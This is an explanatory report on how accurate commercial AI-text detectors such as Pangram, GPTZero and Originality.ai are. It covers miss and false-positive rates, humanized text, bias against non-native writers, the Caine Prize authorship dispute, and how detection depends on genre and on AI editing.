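At a threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37.3% of the passages by Claude Opus 4 and only 2.7% of those by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its AUROC was nevertheless between 0.984 and 0.9999 for Claude Opus 4, depending on the genre, and between 0.992 and 1 for Gemini. The detector nearly always gave Claude's passages higher scores than human ones, but those scores were often below 0.5, so the higher miss rate doesn't mean that Claude wrote much more like a person.

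The novel excerpts show this best. Originality.ai's average score for Claude's excerpts was only 0.42 higher than its average for the human ones, compared with 0.97 for Gemini's. Yet the AUROC for Claude's excerpts was 0.9999. At the Youden threshold for novels, 0.0032, Originality.ai missed 0.2% of Claude's excerpts and flagged about 0.25% of the human ones. Many of Claude's excerpts must therefore have scored low, but still higher than almost all the human ones.

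The table gives Originality.ai's miss rates under four rules for setting the threshold. The last row weights each genre by its number of passages.

| Rule | Human passages flagged | GPT-4.1 missed | Claude Opus 4 missed | Claude Sonnet 4 missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everything | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| One threshold, 1% cap | 1.0% | 3.6% | 13.7% | 5.4% | 0.4% |
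| One threshold, 5% cap | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Youden threshold for each genre | about 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The gap between Claude Opus 4 and Gemini shrinks from 35 percentage points in the first row to less than half a point in the last. Most of the gap came from where the threshold was set, not from difficulty in telling Claude's writing from a person's.

The last row is too optimistic as a forecast, though, because Jabarian and Imas chose those thresholds after seeing which passages were human and then tested them on the same passages. A real user would also have to know the genre of every text and change the threshold to match. With one threshold for all genres and a 1% cap, Originality.ai missed 13.7% of Claude's passages and 0.4% of Gemini's. This is probably because human reviews get higher scores than human novels. The threshold needed to avoid flagging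 too many human reviews is about a hundred times the one that separates human novels from AI ones, and many of Claude's excerpts score between the two.

The 37.3% was a real problem for anyone who used the product at a threshold of 0.5 in 2025, but it is a poor measure of how human-like Claude's writing was.

### Very short passages

Jabarian and Imas separately tested passages of fewer than 50 words, about 160 from each source. They left out Originality.ai because it returned a length error for some of the passages. GPTZero missed 44% of the news passages by Claude Opus 4, and Pangram missed 22%. The rates in this group are all multiples of one ninth, so it probably contained only nine passages, in which case GPTZero missed four and Pangram missed two.

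With the genres combined, which gives steadier estimates, GPTZero missed about 16% of the short passages by Gemini 2.0 Flash and 14% of those by Claude Opus 4, while Pangram missed about 4% and 2%. For restaurant reviews, the false positive rate reached 2.5% with Pangram and 3.3% with GPTZero. At least one of the AI texts was unusually easy to recognize because it was a polite refusal by Claude Sonnet 4 to make a joke. According to Akinode, Pangram had stopped giving verdicts on texts under 50 words by November 2025, so its results here have little bearing on the current product.

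### GPTZero's reply

GPTZero objected that Jabarian and Imas had used the wrong output from its programming interface. The interface returns both the average AI probability of a text's sentences and a separate classification of the whole document. The study used the sentence average, but GPTZero says only the document classification is suitable for deciding whether a text is AI-written. The objection is reasonable because the company trains its network to classify documents and sentences separately, and the two results can disagree.

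The company then reran the test with the document class and reported a detection rate of 99.3%, with one false positive among the 1,992 human passages (0.05%). In the rerun, GPTZero missed 52 of the 7,968 AI passages. In the original study, at a threshold of 0.5, it had missed about 109 and wrongly flagged about 14 human passages.

GPTZero's rerun doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong field, because it also used a newer version of the detector, from December 2025. It also counted "mixed" and "lightly edited by AI" as AI verdicts. The company could have measured the field's effect by running the December version with both fields. The sentence average probably produced few borderline cases in the original data, since GPTZero's error rates hardly changed between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, but it may still have reversed some verdicts.

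GPTZero's page appears to compare its December 2025 detector with versions of its rivals from several months earlier, which would not have had the same chance to improve. The page lists a detection rate of 81.3% and a false positive rate of 0.11% for Originality.ai, exactly the averages from the 2025 study at a threshold of 0.5. For Pangram, it uses the labels that the detector returned when Jabarian and Imas collected their data. GPTZero's advantage over Pangram was also small. It missed 52 AI passages (0.7%) and Pangram missed 85 (1.1%), a difference that GPTZero describes as 40% fewer errors.

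A note on the page gives the number of results for Originality.ai as 6,879, but the error counts and percentages in the table imply about 9,100.

GPTZero's reply does not address humanized text, on which the detector had done worst.

### Humanized text and the reversed ranking

A humanizer rewrites AI text so that detectors will pass it as human. Jabarian and Imas put every AI passage through one such service, StealthGPT, and tested the detectors again. Pangram still missed at most 5% in any combination of genre and model, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. GPTZero's own tests, on 1,000 humanized texts, put the two products in the opposite order:

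| Test | Humanizers | Versions of GPTZero and Pangram | GPTZero missed | Pangram missed | Originality.ai missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1 | 2025 | 26–77% | 0–5% | 2–21% |
| Adam and colleagues | 9 | 4.1b and 3.1 | 6.5% | 50.3% | 42.7% |
| Adam and Cui | more than 12 | 4.3b and 3.2 | 8.2% | 31.9% | 42.7% |

Both results could be correct. All the detectors changed between the tests, and GPTZero had worked specifically on this weakness. The texts also differed, since Jabarian and Imas used one humanizer on output from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, while GPTZero used many humanizers but only OpenAI models. A detector can recognize one humanizer's output very well and another's poorly.

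GPTZero also had an advantage in its own test. Adam and colleagues say they trained their detector on a limited amount of text from a list of humanizers, and they refer to the same list for the services in the test. Even if no individual text was in both sets, GPTZero had already been trained on output from the services in the test. The results are good evidence that the training worked on those services, but weaker evidence about a new one, and they can't establish that GPTZero is generally better than Pangram at this task.

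The page by Adam and Cui also gives Originality.ai a false positive rate of 0% on this test, but that figure is meaningless because the results included no human texts. The table lists the detector's accuracy as 57.3%, the same as its detection rate. If the results had included human texts and the detector had flagged none of them, its accuracy would have been higher than its detection rate.

### Other reasons why results differ

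On ordinary AI text, GPTZero's benchmark agrees with the Chicago study more than the humanizer results might suggest. It uses 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts for each kind of writing, with the AI texts split equally among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. On essays, Adam and Cui found detection rates of 100% for GPTZero, 99.8% for Pangram and 99.2% for Originality.ai. Most of GPTZero's lead comes from product reviews, where it detected 99.0% of AI texts, compared with 86.6% for Pangram and 82.6% for Originality.ai. A vendor can therefore change its average considerably by choosing which kinds of text to include, even if it reports every result accurately. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of standard test sets creates a risk of cherry-picking.

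Test results depend on a detector's version as much as its brand, but many studies don't report the version. A University of Maryland study that Pangram promotes for its results on humanized text used a version of GPTZero from January 2025. Adam and Cui complain that this date appears only in the raw data and that the researchers don't list Pangram's version.

Originality.ai sells more than one detection model, which may be why tests disagree about its main weakness. Jabarian and Imas tested its "Turbo" model, which missed a lot of AI text but flagged only 0.1% of human passages. Adam and Cui tested "lite-102" on peer reviews of scientific papers, where it caught 98.3% of the AI texts but also flagged 5.3% of the human ones. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also says that Originality.ai labels text as AI too readily. That study compared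 seven detectors by their accuracy at a fixed threshold, and Pangram scored 0.982, GPTZero 0.909 and Originality.ai 0.897. It used this measure instead of the AUROC to see how often a detector would actually flag a text.

Counting mixed labels as detections lowers the miss rate, but it can also add many false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT, which could be assumed to be human. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI". Counting "mixed" labels and lower-confidence verdicts as well raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. Pangram's rate was also much higher with mixed labels included. A tester who counts mixed labels for AI texts but ignores them for human texts would make any detector look better than it is.

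Shared test sets would remove some of these differences, but they age quickly. The best known is RAID, which Dugan and colleagues published in 2024. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 human texts from RAID but generated its own AI texts with three recent models, because RAID's AI texts came from older models and newer ones might be harder to detect. Pangram and GPTZero both caught all of the AI texts and flagged none of the human ones. However, a detector with a false positive rate of 1.5% could still make no errors on 200 human texts, so this test can't distinguish a very good detector from a decent one.

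### Tests from late 2026

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) has since tested Pangram 4 on a much larger sample of 20,100 web pages from a control period, when the researchers assumed there was almost no AI text online. Pangram flagged two pages, or about 0.01%. A cheaper open detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages, but Pangram found no AI writing in any of those.

Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of AI texts in languages other than English, while the open detector caught 36.3%. Adam and Cui had reported 96.5% for the older Pangram 3.2 on texts in 24 languages. Pangram is unlikely to have become that much worse between versions, so the difference probably comes from the test texts. A detection rate for "non-English text" depends heavily on which languages and models the tester includes.

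GPTZero says its new version, 5.0, is the most accurate detector on nine of 11 benchmarks, ahead of Pangram 4, and has a false positive rate below 1 in 50,000 essay-length texts. To support a rate that low, a tester would need about 150,000 human essays with no false positives. The company is offering $1,000 to the first person who finds an unmodified human text of at least 750 words, from 2020 or earlier, that the detector calls AI. The prize may turn up mistakes, but it can't establish how common they are, because nobody counts the texts that people try without success.

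## How often are human writers wrongly flagged, and which ones?

To measure a false positive rate, a tester needs texts that were definitely written by people. Most testers use writing from before November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, because few people had a language model that could write for them before then.

Tests on old published text can make the error rate look too low. Developers also train their detectors on old human writing, and a detector trained on a text labeled "human" will probably call it human again. Unpublished text avoids this problem because developers can't have trained on it. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) describes running Pangram on about 80,000 words of the blogger's own writing, most of it from two unpublished novels that predate ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none of it, but the result covers only one writer.

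The other limit of tests on old writing is that people may write differently now than they did in 2019. Alex Kirshner, a journalist quoted in The Week's *Pangram* (2026), uses AI and worries about having "started to internalize" how a chatbot thinks. Kirshner now checks articles with Pangram before publication and has rewritten sentences to pass its check. If many writers pick up a chatbot's habits, detectors will flag more human text than these tests predict. This is hard to measure because testers can rarely be sure that a text from 2026 was written without AI.

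### The rule of three

If a detector flags none of *n* human texts, the *rule of three* puts an upper limit of about 3 ÷ *n* on its false positive rate. The limit comes from a short calculation. If the true rate is *p* and the tester picks the texts at random, the chance that the detector flags none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts, a test on 100 such texts has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding no errors.

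Statisticians usually set the upper limit on *p* at the value that gives a clean result a 5% chance. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives a limit of about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If a detector flags none of 495 human texts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one text in 165. For the 25,996 student essays on which Pangram reports no errors, the limit is about one in 8,700.

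The rule works only if the texts are independent and typical of the writing the detector will be used on. Whitcomb could cut 80,000 words into 400 passages and calculate a limit of 0.75%, but that figure would apply only to Whitcomb. The rule also applies separately to each group of writers. If a large test includes only 60 essays by dyslexic students and the detector flags none of them, its false positive rate for dyslexic students could still be 5%.

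### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* offers some of the best outside evidence on false positives. It covers applications to an American master's program in public policy, including three rounds from 2020 to 2022. Each applicant wrote five essays of 250 to 500 words. The essays sat in private application files, so the detectors' developers are unlikely to have trained on them. The researchers ran them through GPTZero 3.9 and Pangram 3.1, and counted flags in several ways:

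| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged, 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| GPTZero: "AI" with any confidence | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed" with high confidence | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed" with any confidence | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% |

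GPTZero's false-positive rate rose roughly tenfold from the strictest rule to the loosest, mostly because of the mixed labels and less because of the lower-confidence verdicts. A school that suspects every applicant whose result isn't "human" would therefore wrongly suspect many more applicants than one that acts only on confident "AI" verdicts.

The rates are higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant had five essays that could be flagged. Under GPTZero's loosest rule, 6.4% of the 2020 applicants had at least one flagged essay. If the errors had been random across essays, the figure would have been about 6.8%. If GPTZero had repeatedly flagged the same few applicants because of their style, the figure would have been much lower. Its errors on these essays therefore seem to have been close to random.

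The 2022 figures are less certain than the others. The application deadline was December 1, one day after ChatGPT's release, and the researchers assume that no applicant used a language model, though less accessible ones already existed. If mixed labels count as flags, Pangram flagged at least one essay by 7.2% of applicants in 2021 and 11.9% in 2022. That rise is too large to be chance alone. Some applicants may have used an earlier AI writing tool, in which case Pangram was right to flag them, or the essays may have changed in some other way.

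The researchers cleaned the files before the test, removing headers, essay questions and formatting left over from file conversion. Across all six years, the cleaning changed the labels of 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to non-AI. Some of the 865 may have been AI-written, since half of the application rounds came after ChatGPT's release. But stray material around an essay can evidently affect its label, so an admissions office that uploads raw files may get more false positives than the table shows.

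### Writers whose first language is not English

Much of the worry about unfair detectors goes back to one small experiment. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors, including early-2023 versions of GPTZero and Originality.ai, on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 TOEFL essays. The TOEFL is an English test for foreign students, and these essays came from a Chinese education forum. On average, the detectors flagged about 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

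Liang and colleagues attributed the false positives to low perplexity. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words, which makes their text more predictable and so lowers its perplexity. To test this, they had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with richer vocabulary, and the average false positive rate fell to about 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, their rate rose to about 57%.

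The two groups of students differed in age and task as well as first language, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing in a second language. The rewriting experiments are stronger evidence because they changed the vocabulary of the same essays. Together, these results are good evidence that detectors in early 2023 had a serious *detector bias*, a difference in error rates caused by a detector's design or threshold. They can't show how later versions behave, and GPTZero has since replaced its perplexity-based method with a trained network.

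Newer tests have not found a gap of that size in the leading commercial products. The admissions study found no evidence that essays written before ChatGPT were wrongly flagged more often when the applicants were international or had taken the TOEFL or IELTS, a similar test. The researchers, who were given free access by GPTZero, found so few false positives that they could have missed a modest difference between the groups. They could not have missed one as large as the 2023 gap, because GPTZero's strictest rule flagged at most 0.3% of all essays in any of the three years.

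In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay by 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. Greater use of AI by international applicants is a more likely explanation than bias in the detector, because bias should also have produced a gap in essays written before ChatGPT.

In another test, published in 2026, researchers at the Free University of Brussels found that Pangram and two other detectors did not wrongly flag any English writing by non-native speakers, according to BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026). The other two were Turnitin and Copyleaks, and GPTZero had a small false positive rate, according to a passage Whitcomb quotes from the study. The researchers still recommend treating a detector's result only as a first flag for further investigation.

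Pangram tested its detector on American student essays, including some by students still learning English, and reports no false positives. Emily Bender, the linguist who wrote *Pangram is not an oracle*, finds the perfect score suspicious because in her field, perfect results usually point to a mistake in the test, such as including texts from the training data. She doesn't show that Pangram made such a mistake, but an outside test on unpublished essays would be more convincing.

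The 2023 experiment found that older detectors were biased against language learners, most of whom write very differently from a published novelist in Lagos or Harare. People still cite the result as evidence of a broader bias. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026), for example, links to Stanford's article about it as evidence that detectors are biased against people who speak "non-standard" English.

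### Professionally edited writing

The published evidence gives little sign that editing often leads the best detectors to flag human writing, although good editors remove mistakes, awkward phrases and repetition, which might make prose look more like a chatbot's. More than half of the human passages in the Chicago study came from novels and news articles, which had presumably been edited, and Pangram flagged none of those passages. Running the same manuscripts through a detector before and after editing would test the effect more directly.

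Some professional writers report false positives. *The Detector and the Discreditor* says the essayist Freddie deBoer got a result of 100% AI from Pangram, and describes him as never having used AI in his work. Such cases can occur even when the error rate is very low. According to The Week, Pangram claims to misidentify AI use in one of 24,000 cases. If that is its false positive rate, it would still wrongly flag about 42 of every million human texts, and some of their writers would have large audiences.

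Individual reports of false positives are also hard to check. Whitcomb describes an academic who said on social media that Pangram had flagged papers from 2016 and earlier. The flagged text was an abstract of about 200 words, and Pangram's chief executive disputed that it was written before AI. A report needs the exact text and a reliable date to count as evidence.

Short texts are also more likely to be wrongly flagged, so a blurb or an abstract carries a higher risk than a chapter by the same writer. For texts of 50 to 99 words, Pangram 4's technical report gives a false positive rate of about 0.02%, as Whitcomb reads it, which is still low but about five times the company's figure of one in 24,000.

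### The Caine Prize dispute

In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with his short story *The Blue Fighter*. Days later, *The Atlantic* published Vauhini Vara's article *Yet Another Prizewinner Seems to Be AI*. Pangram had labeled all of Kundizeza's story AI-generated except an excerpt from another author's poem, according to *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI to write his story* (Mutsaka, 2026).

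Vara had other evidence besides that result. She told the BBC that Pangram had rated every earlier Caine Prize winner she tried as 100% human. It gave the same rating to a story Kundizeza published in 2021, which she thought was so different in tone from the new one that another person might have written it. She also pointed to the new story's many metaphors and repeated use of one construction, as in "Not with anger, but with the quiet resignation". She accepted that no detector is always right.

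Kundizeza denied using AI. He said the story drew on a poem by the South African writer Vangile Gantsho about her father's obsession with building fish tanks, and on his own family, including his father, an accountant who quit his job to grow tomatoes. He also said he could document how the story developed. In reply to Vara's comparison with the 2021 story, he wrote that authors work in different styles and can improve a lot in five years.

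The earlier prizewinners are a useful comparison because they are also edited African fiction, but there are few of them, since the prize dates only from 2000. Even if Vara tested 25 stories, the false positive rate for this kind of writing could be as high as 12%, by the rule of three. Pangram's developers may also have trained the detector on some of the stories, since all of them are published.

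#### Two kinds of bias

Some of Kundizeza's defenders argue that the software is biased because African schools teach a formal English that resembles a chatbot's. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me*, Olang' (2025) describes a client who asked for a rewrite with "a more human touch". Olang' concedes that the client had a point, since Olang' and ChatGPT both favor balanced sentences and transitional phrases. Pan African Review's *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial* makes a similar argument about Jerry Falade, a Nigerian writer in the United States whose agents withdrew his crime novel after a reported offer of more than $2 million. It says that teachers in former British colonies stressed correctness and formal composition, and that institutions now treat mastery of standard English as suspicious.

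The 2023 experiment on TOEFL essays, which the essay cites, is poor evidence that detectors are biased against polished formal English. The detectors flagged the TOEFL essays because their vocabulary was limited, and flagged far fewer once ChatGPT had made it richer.

Other critics are more concerned with whose work people choose to check. The Nigerian publisher Modupe Daramola said on X that Black and African writers face disproportionate scrutiny, and the Zimbabwean novelist Joe Ruzvidzo called the practice "literary stop-and-frisk". All the authors accused in 2026's literary-award scandals were nonwhite, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). Even if a detector had the same error rate for everyone, it would harm African writers more if editors and journalists ran it mainly on their work. Settling that complaint would require a record of which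 manuscripts people check and why, which tests of the software can't provide.

#### The test on the *Pan African Review*

A blogger who writes as Cremieux ran Pangram on 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* published before 2024. According to Whitcomb, Pangram flagged none of them, but the share of articles it flagged began to rise in 2024 and rose steeply in 2025 and 2026. If the formal English taught in African schools were enough to trigger the detector, it should have flagged many of the older articles too.

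This is good evidence against a large bias. But with only 150 articles, the true rate for such writing could still be about 2%, and magazine articles may not resemble literary fiction. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told Cremieux that the company had not trained on the magazine, though outsiders have only the company's word for this.

Pangram also labeled one of the magazine's articles, which argues that the bias exists, as 100% AI-generated. Whitcomb treats this as an embarrassment for people who say the bias exists, but it counts against their argument only if the label is correct, which is the point in dispute. Even if the label is correct, an author's use of AI would not make the argument wrong.

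#### What a good test record says about one story

Emily Bender wrote her article in response to Vara's accusation. She explains that accuracy describes a detector's record on a particular set of test texts, so a high figure can't establish whether the detector's verdict on *The Blue Fighter* is correct. She also criticizes Pangram for a page on its website headlined "AI is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction", which supports the claim only with Pangram's own scores.

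That page concerns the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. According to Kejera, Pangram analyzed the winning stories since 2012 and concluded that three writers had used at least some AI. One was Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, whose story had already drawn accusations. Without independent evidence about how the three wrote, nobody can tell whether these results are correct detections or false positives.

A detector's record still matters despite Bender's objection. If Pangram very rarely flags human stories of this kind, a flag is a good reason to investigate, though how good a reason also depends on how many such stories are AI-written. Vara and Bender disagree mainly about what an accuser needs before naming someone in public. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize's board, told the BBC that she did not object to using AI to check entries, only to treating it as "a final arbiter". She wished that *The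 Atlantic* had investigated further before publishing.

The board opened its own review on October 11 and announced the result a month later. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, the reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator analyzed the metadata of his drafts. They found four Word documents representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing between April and June 2025. The review found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story, and the board let the award stand. It added that detection tools alone cannot reliably determine authorship.

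The review drew on the drafts and correspondence, which Pangram never analyzes. Neither a detector's score nor a file's editing time directly records who composed each sentence. But a drafting history is at least about this particular story, while a detector's error rate is measured on other people's texts. For 2027, the prize will require AI declarations for all submissions and from shortlisted writers, and it will publish a procedure for handling future concerns.

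## How does detection depend on the kind of text and on how AI was used?

Commercial detectors catch nearly all the text that a model writes from a short, plain prompt. They miss more when the model imitates a particular author, especially in scientific writing. Their results vary widely on human drafts that a model has edited, partly because they differ in what counts as AI text.

### Imitating an author

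In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measured how imitating a human author's style affects detection. It collected 495 human passages from before 2022, each about 500 words long. They came from 99 well-known authors, five from each, and were split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote two passages per author. For the first, the model read the author's five passages and wrote a new piece in the same style, on a subject it chose. For the second, the testers gave the same model a plain prompt on that subject, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". Because the two passages share a topic, the topic can't explain why a detector catches one and misses the other.

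The testers removed titles and headings, which might have given the AI passages away, and trimmed the endings because GPT-5.5 tended to write too much. They ran Pangram 3.3.2, GPTZero's model of May 11, 2026, and Originality.ai's Turbo 3.0.2 at their default settings, and counted only a clear "AI" verdict as a detection:

| Detector | Human passages flagged (of 495) | Plain prompt, missed (of 297) | Imitation, missed (of 297) |
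|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 (10.1%) |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 (0.7%) | 32 (10.8%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 (3.8%) | 1 (0.3%) | 53 (17.8%) |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction. In the 2025 Chicago study, its Turbo model had the opposite weakness, with hardly any false positives but many missed AI texts. The company may have lowered its threshold since then, though the texts and models also differed.

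Pangram and GPTZero labeled some of the imitations "mixed". These counted as misses because a model had written every word. Counting them as detections lowers Pangram's misses from 30 to 18 (6.1%) and GPTZero's from 32 to 26 (8.8%). Originality.ai has no such label. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero labeled any of the human passages "mixed", so counting that label as a detection would have added no false positives in this test, unlike in the test on old admissions essays.

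The misses were very unevenly spread across genres. This table gives the number of imitations that each detector missed, out of 33 for each model:

| Detector | Genre | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | All three (of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | Fiction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pangram | Blogs | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Pangram | Scientific | 4 | 5 | 16 | 25 |
| GPTZero | Fiction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
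| GPTZero | Blogs | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| GPTZero | Scientific | 5 | 7 | 12 | 24 |
| Originality.ai | Fiction | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Originality.ai | Blogs | 3 | 11 | 5 | 19 |
| Originality.ai | Scientific | 7 | 13 | 9 | 29 |

Each detector was tested on 33 passages per model in each genre, so a single passage changes the miss rate by three percentage points. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific passages, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 33% and 65%. Even when a detector missed none of the 33, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9%, by the rule of three. The difference between genres is more certain, because all three detectors missed about a quarter or more of the scientific imitations and no more than 5% of the fictional ones.

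### Why scientific writing is harder

The usual explanation is that conventional prose leaves a writer fewer choices. A short story can open in many ways, and the openings a model uses most often differ from a person's. A proof about even numbers will probably begin "Let n be an even integer" whether a person or a model writes it.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a passage contains 20 turns of phrase that are each twice as common in AI text as in human text. If they occur independently, the whole combination is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as common in AI text. In a passage with room for only five such phrases, the ratio is 32. (Very short passages are hard for the same reason.)

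But genre alone can't explain the misses, because the same detectors missed at most one of the 99 scientific passages that models wrote from plain prompts. A model given only a few words of instruction may write a general explanation in its usual style, while a model that has read five passages by a scientist can copy the conventions of a paper. Those conventions would then make AI text harder to detect only when the model follows them. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 missed 0.00% of 48,443 AI-written academic texts and 0.23% of creative ones, the opposite order from the imitation test. A miss rate for "academic writing" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompts.

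How well a detector handles a genre also depends on its training. In the tests by Adam and colleagues, Pangram 3.1 caught 99.8% of AI essays but only 87.2% of AI abstracts. GPTZero caught 99.2% of the same abstracts and did worst on creative writing, at 97.4%. If formulaic prose simply hid a model's habits, both detectors should have struggled with abstracts. Results also vary with the detector's version. *Hitting a Moving Target*, a paper from June 2026, found that Pangram 3.2 labeled 66% of GPT-5.4's plainly prompted abstracts as human, and far fewer after the May update.

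The most direct test of the explanation comes from *SnapJudge*, which looked at mathematical papers, where the conventions are strictest. The researchers removed a proof or a paragraph of prose from a paper written before 2022, gave a model the rest of the paper, and asked it to fill the gap in the same style. They then ran detectors on the LaTeX source, the code that mathematicians use to typeset papers. For passages by five frontier models, the detection rates were:

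| Detector | Prose | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2, its own labels | 58.1% | 13.4% |
| Pangram 4, its own labels | 79.7% | 36.3% |
| Pangram 4, threshold reset to allow 0.1% false positives | 90.8% | 87.5% |
| Detector trained on such passages, 0.1% false positives | 95.7% | 93.8% |

The third row shows that proofs mostly don't hide a model's traces, although the second row seems to suggest they do. Pangram 4 usually scored AI proofs higher than human ones, but not high enough to cross its threshold. Resetting the threshold closed most of the gap between proofs and prose, and training on proofs closed more of it.

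The last two rows somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because the researchers chose Pangram's new threshold on the same 3,000 human passages that they used in the test, and trained their own detector on passages made in the same way as the test passages. The constraint on wording also still had some effect. Detection became harder as the share of formulas in a passage rose, although the trained detectors caught more than 80% of the proofs that consisted mainly of formulas. In mathematics, at least, conventional writing contains less evidence of AI, but most of the misses came from detectors that had not been adjusted for it. Nobody has repeated this experiment on imitations of individual scientists like those in the Epoch AI test.

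### Measuring how much a model changed

In all these tests a model had written the entire passage, but people more often ask for help with their own text. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study in which about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT asked it to modify text the user had supplied.

Human and AI writing can mix in two ways. A person and a model can write separate paragraphs, in which case each word has one author and a detector can look for the boundary. A model can also paraphrase a person's paragraph, which keeps the person's ideas but changes the wording throughout, so individual words can no longer be attributed to one or the other. For this second kind of text, Thai and colleagues estimate how much the model changed the original.

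EditLens estimates how much AI has edited a text. Its training data came from applying 303 AI editing prompts to human texts, with requests ranging from correcting mistakes to adding description. A program converted each original and its edited version into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then computed the distance between the two, on a scale from 0 for an unedited text to 1 for a wholly generated one. EditLens learns to predict this distance from the edited version alone, because a teacher normally has only what the student handed in. Three people with long experience of AI writing compared pairs of edited texts, and their judgments about which had more AI editing broadly matched the distances.

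Pangram has used this method since version 3.0. Pangram gives the example of a human paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro that ChatGPT edited in three ways:

| Request to ChatGPT | Score | Pangram 3.0's label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean it up for a literary journal | 0.52 | Lightly edited |
| Make the language more vibrant | 0.79 | Moderately edited |
| Rewrite it in the style of Ishiguro | 0.89 | Fully AI |

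These scores can't be compared with those from later versions. Version 3.3 rescaled them, and on its scale a score of 0.79 means AI.

*MixDetect*, a method published in September 2026, separately estimates which words a model edited and how heavily it edited them, whereas a single score combines the two. It would therefore give different results for a text with a few rewritten sentences and a text with light changes throughout. Its estimate of the amount of AI editing rose when a model edited a text again, fell when a person edited AI text, and hardly changed when one person edited another's writing.

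### Where vendors and testers draw the line

Pangram defines light assistance as surface changes, such as corrections to spelling and grammar, and moderate assistance as rewriting or adding to the text. It admits that the exact line between them is "more of an art than a science". When it introduced these labels in December 2025, free users saw lightly assisted text as human and moderately assisted text as AI, so two people could get different verdicts on one document from the same detector. A stricter line also produces more false positives. By the company's own figures, version 3.0 labeled about one human essay in 15,000 as fully AI-generated, but labeled about one in 630 as something other than human.

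GPTZero's "polished" class covers only texts in which the amount of character changes falls between two limits. Adam and colleagues tested the class on 4,631 polished texts:

| GPTZero's verdict | Texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | 4,175 | 90.2% |
| AI | 247 | 5.3% |
| Human | 205 | 4.4% |
| Mixed | 4 | 0.1% |

The texts that GPTZero classified as AI had changed more, on average, than those it classified as human. Its detection rate on this set is 95.5% if any verdict in its AI class counts as a detection, including "polished", and 5.3% if only a verdict of AI authorship counts. The limits also exclude the borderline cases, which makes the task easier.

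Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, found that two widely used research benchmarks, DetectRL and Mixset, label every document that went through a model as AI, including some that the model left unchanged.

#### One paragraph under several definitions

Suppose a student writes: "The library were closed on Monday, so I done my reading in the café accross the road. It was loud but I got through two chapters before my lunch arrived." A chatbot corrects "were", "done" and "accross" and adds a comma, changing three of the 30 words.

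The corrected paragraph counts as AI text in a benchmark that includes anything a model has written or edited, but as human text if a model must have supplied at least half the words. It is lightly assisted under Pangram's definitions. GPTZero's developers might leave it out of their polished class, since only about eight of its 150 characters changed.

Now suppose a tester has 100 paragraphs like this one and 100 that a model wrote from scratch. A detector flags five of the corrected paragraphs and 98 of the others (these numbers are invented):

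| What the tester counts as AI text | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anything a model has touched | 103 of 200 (51.5%) | No human texts in the test |
| At least half the words from a model | 98 of 100 (98%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
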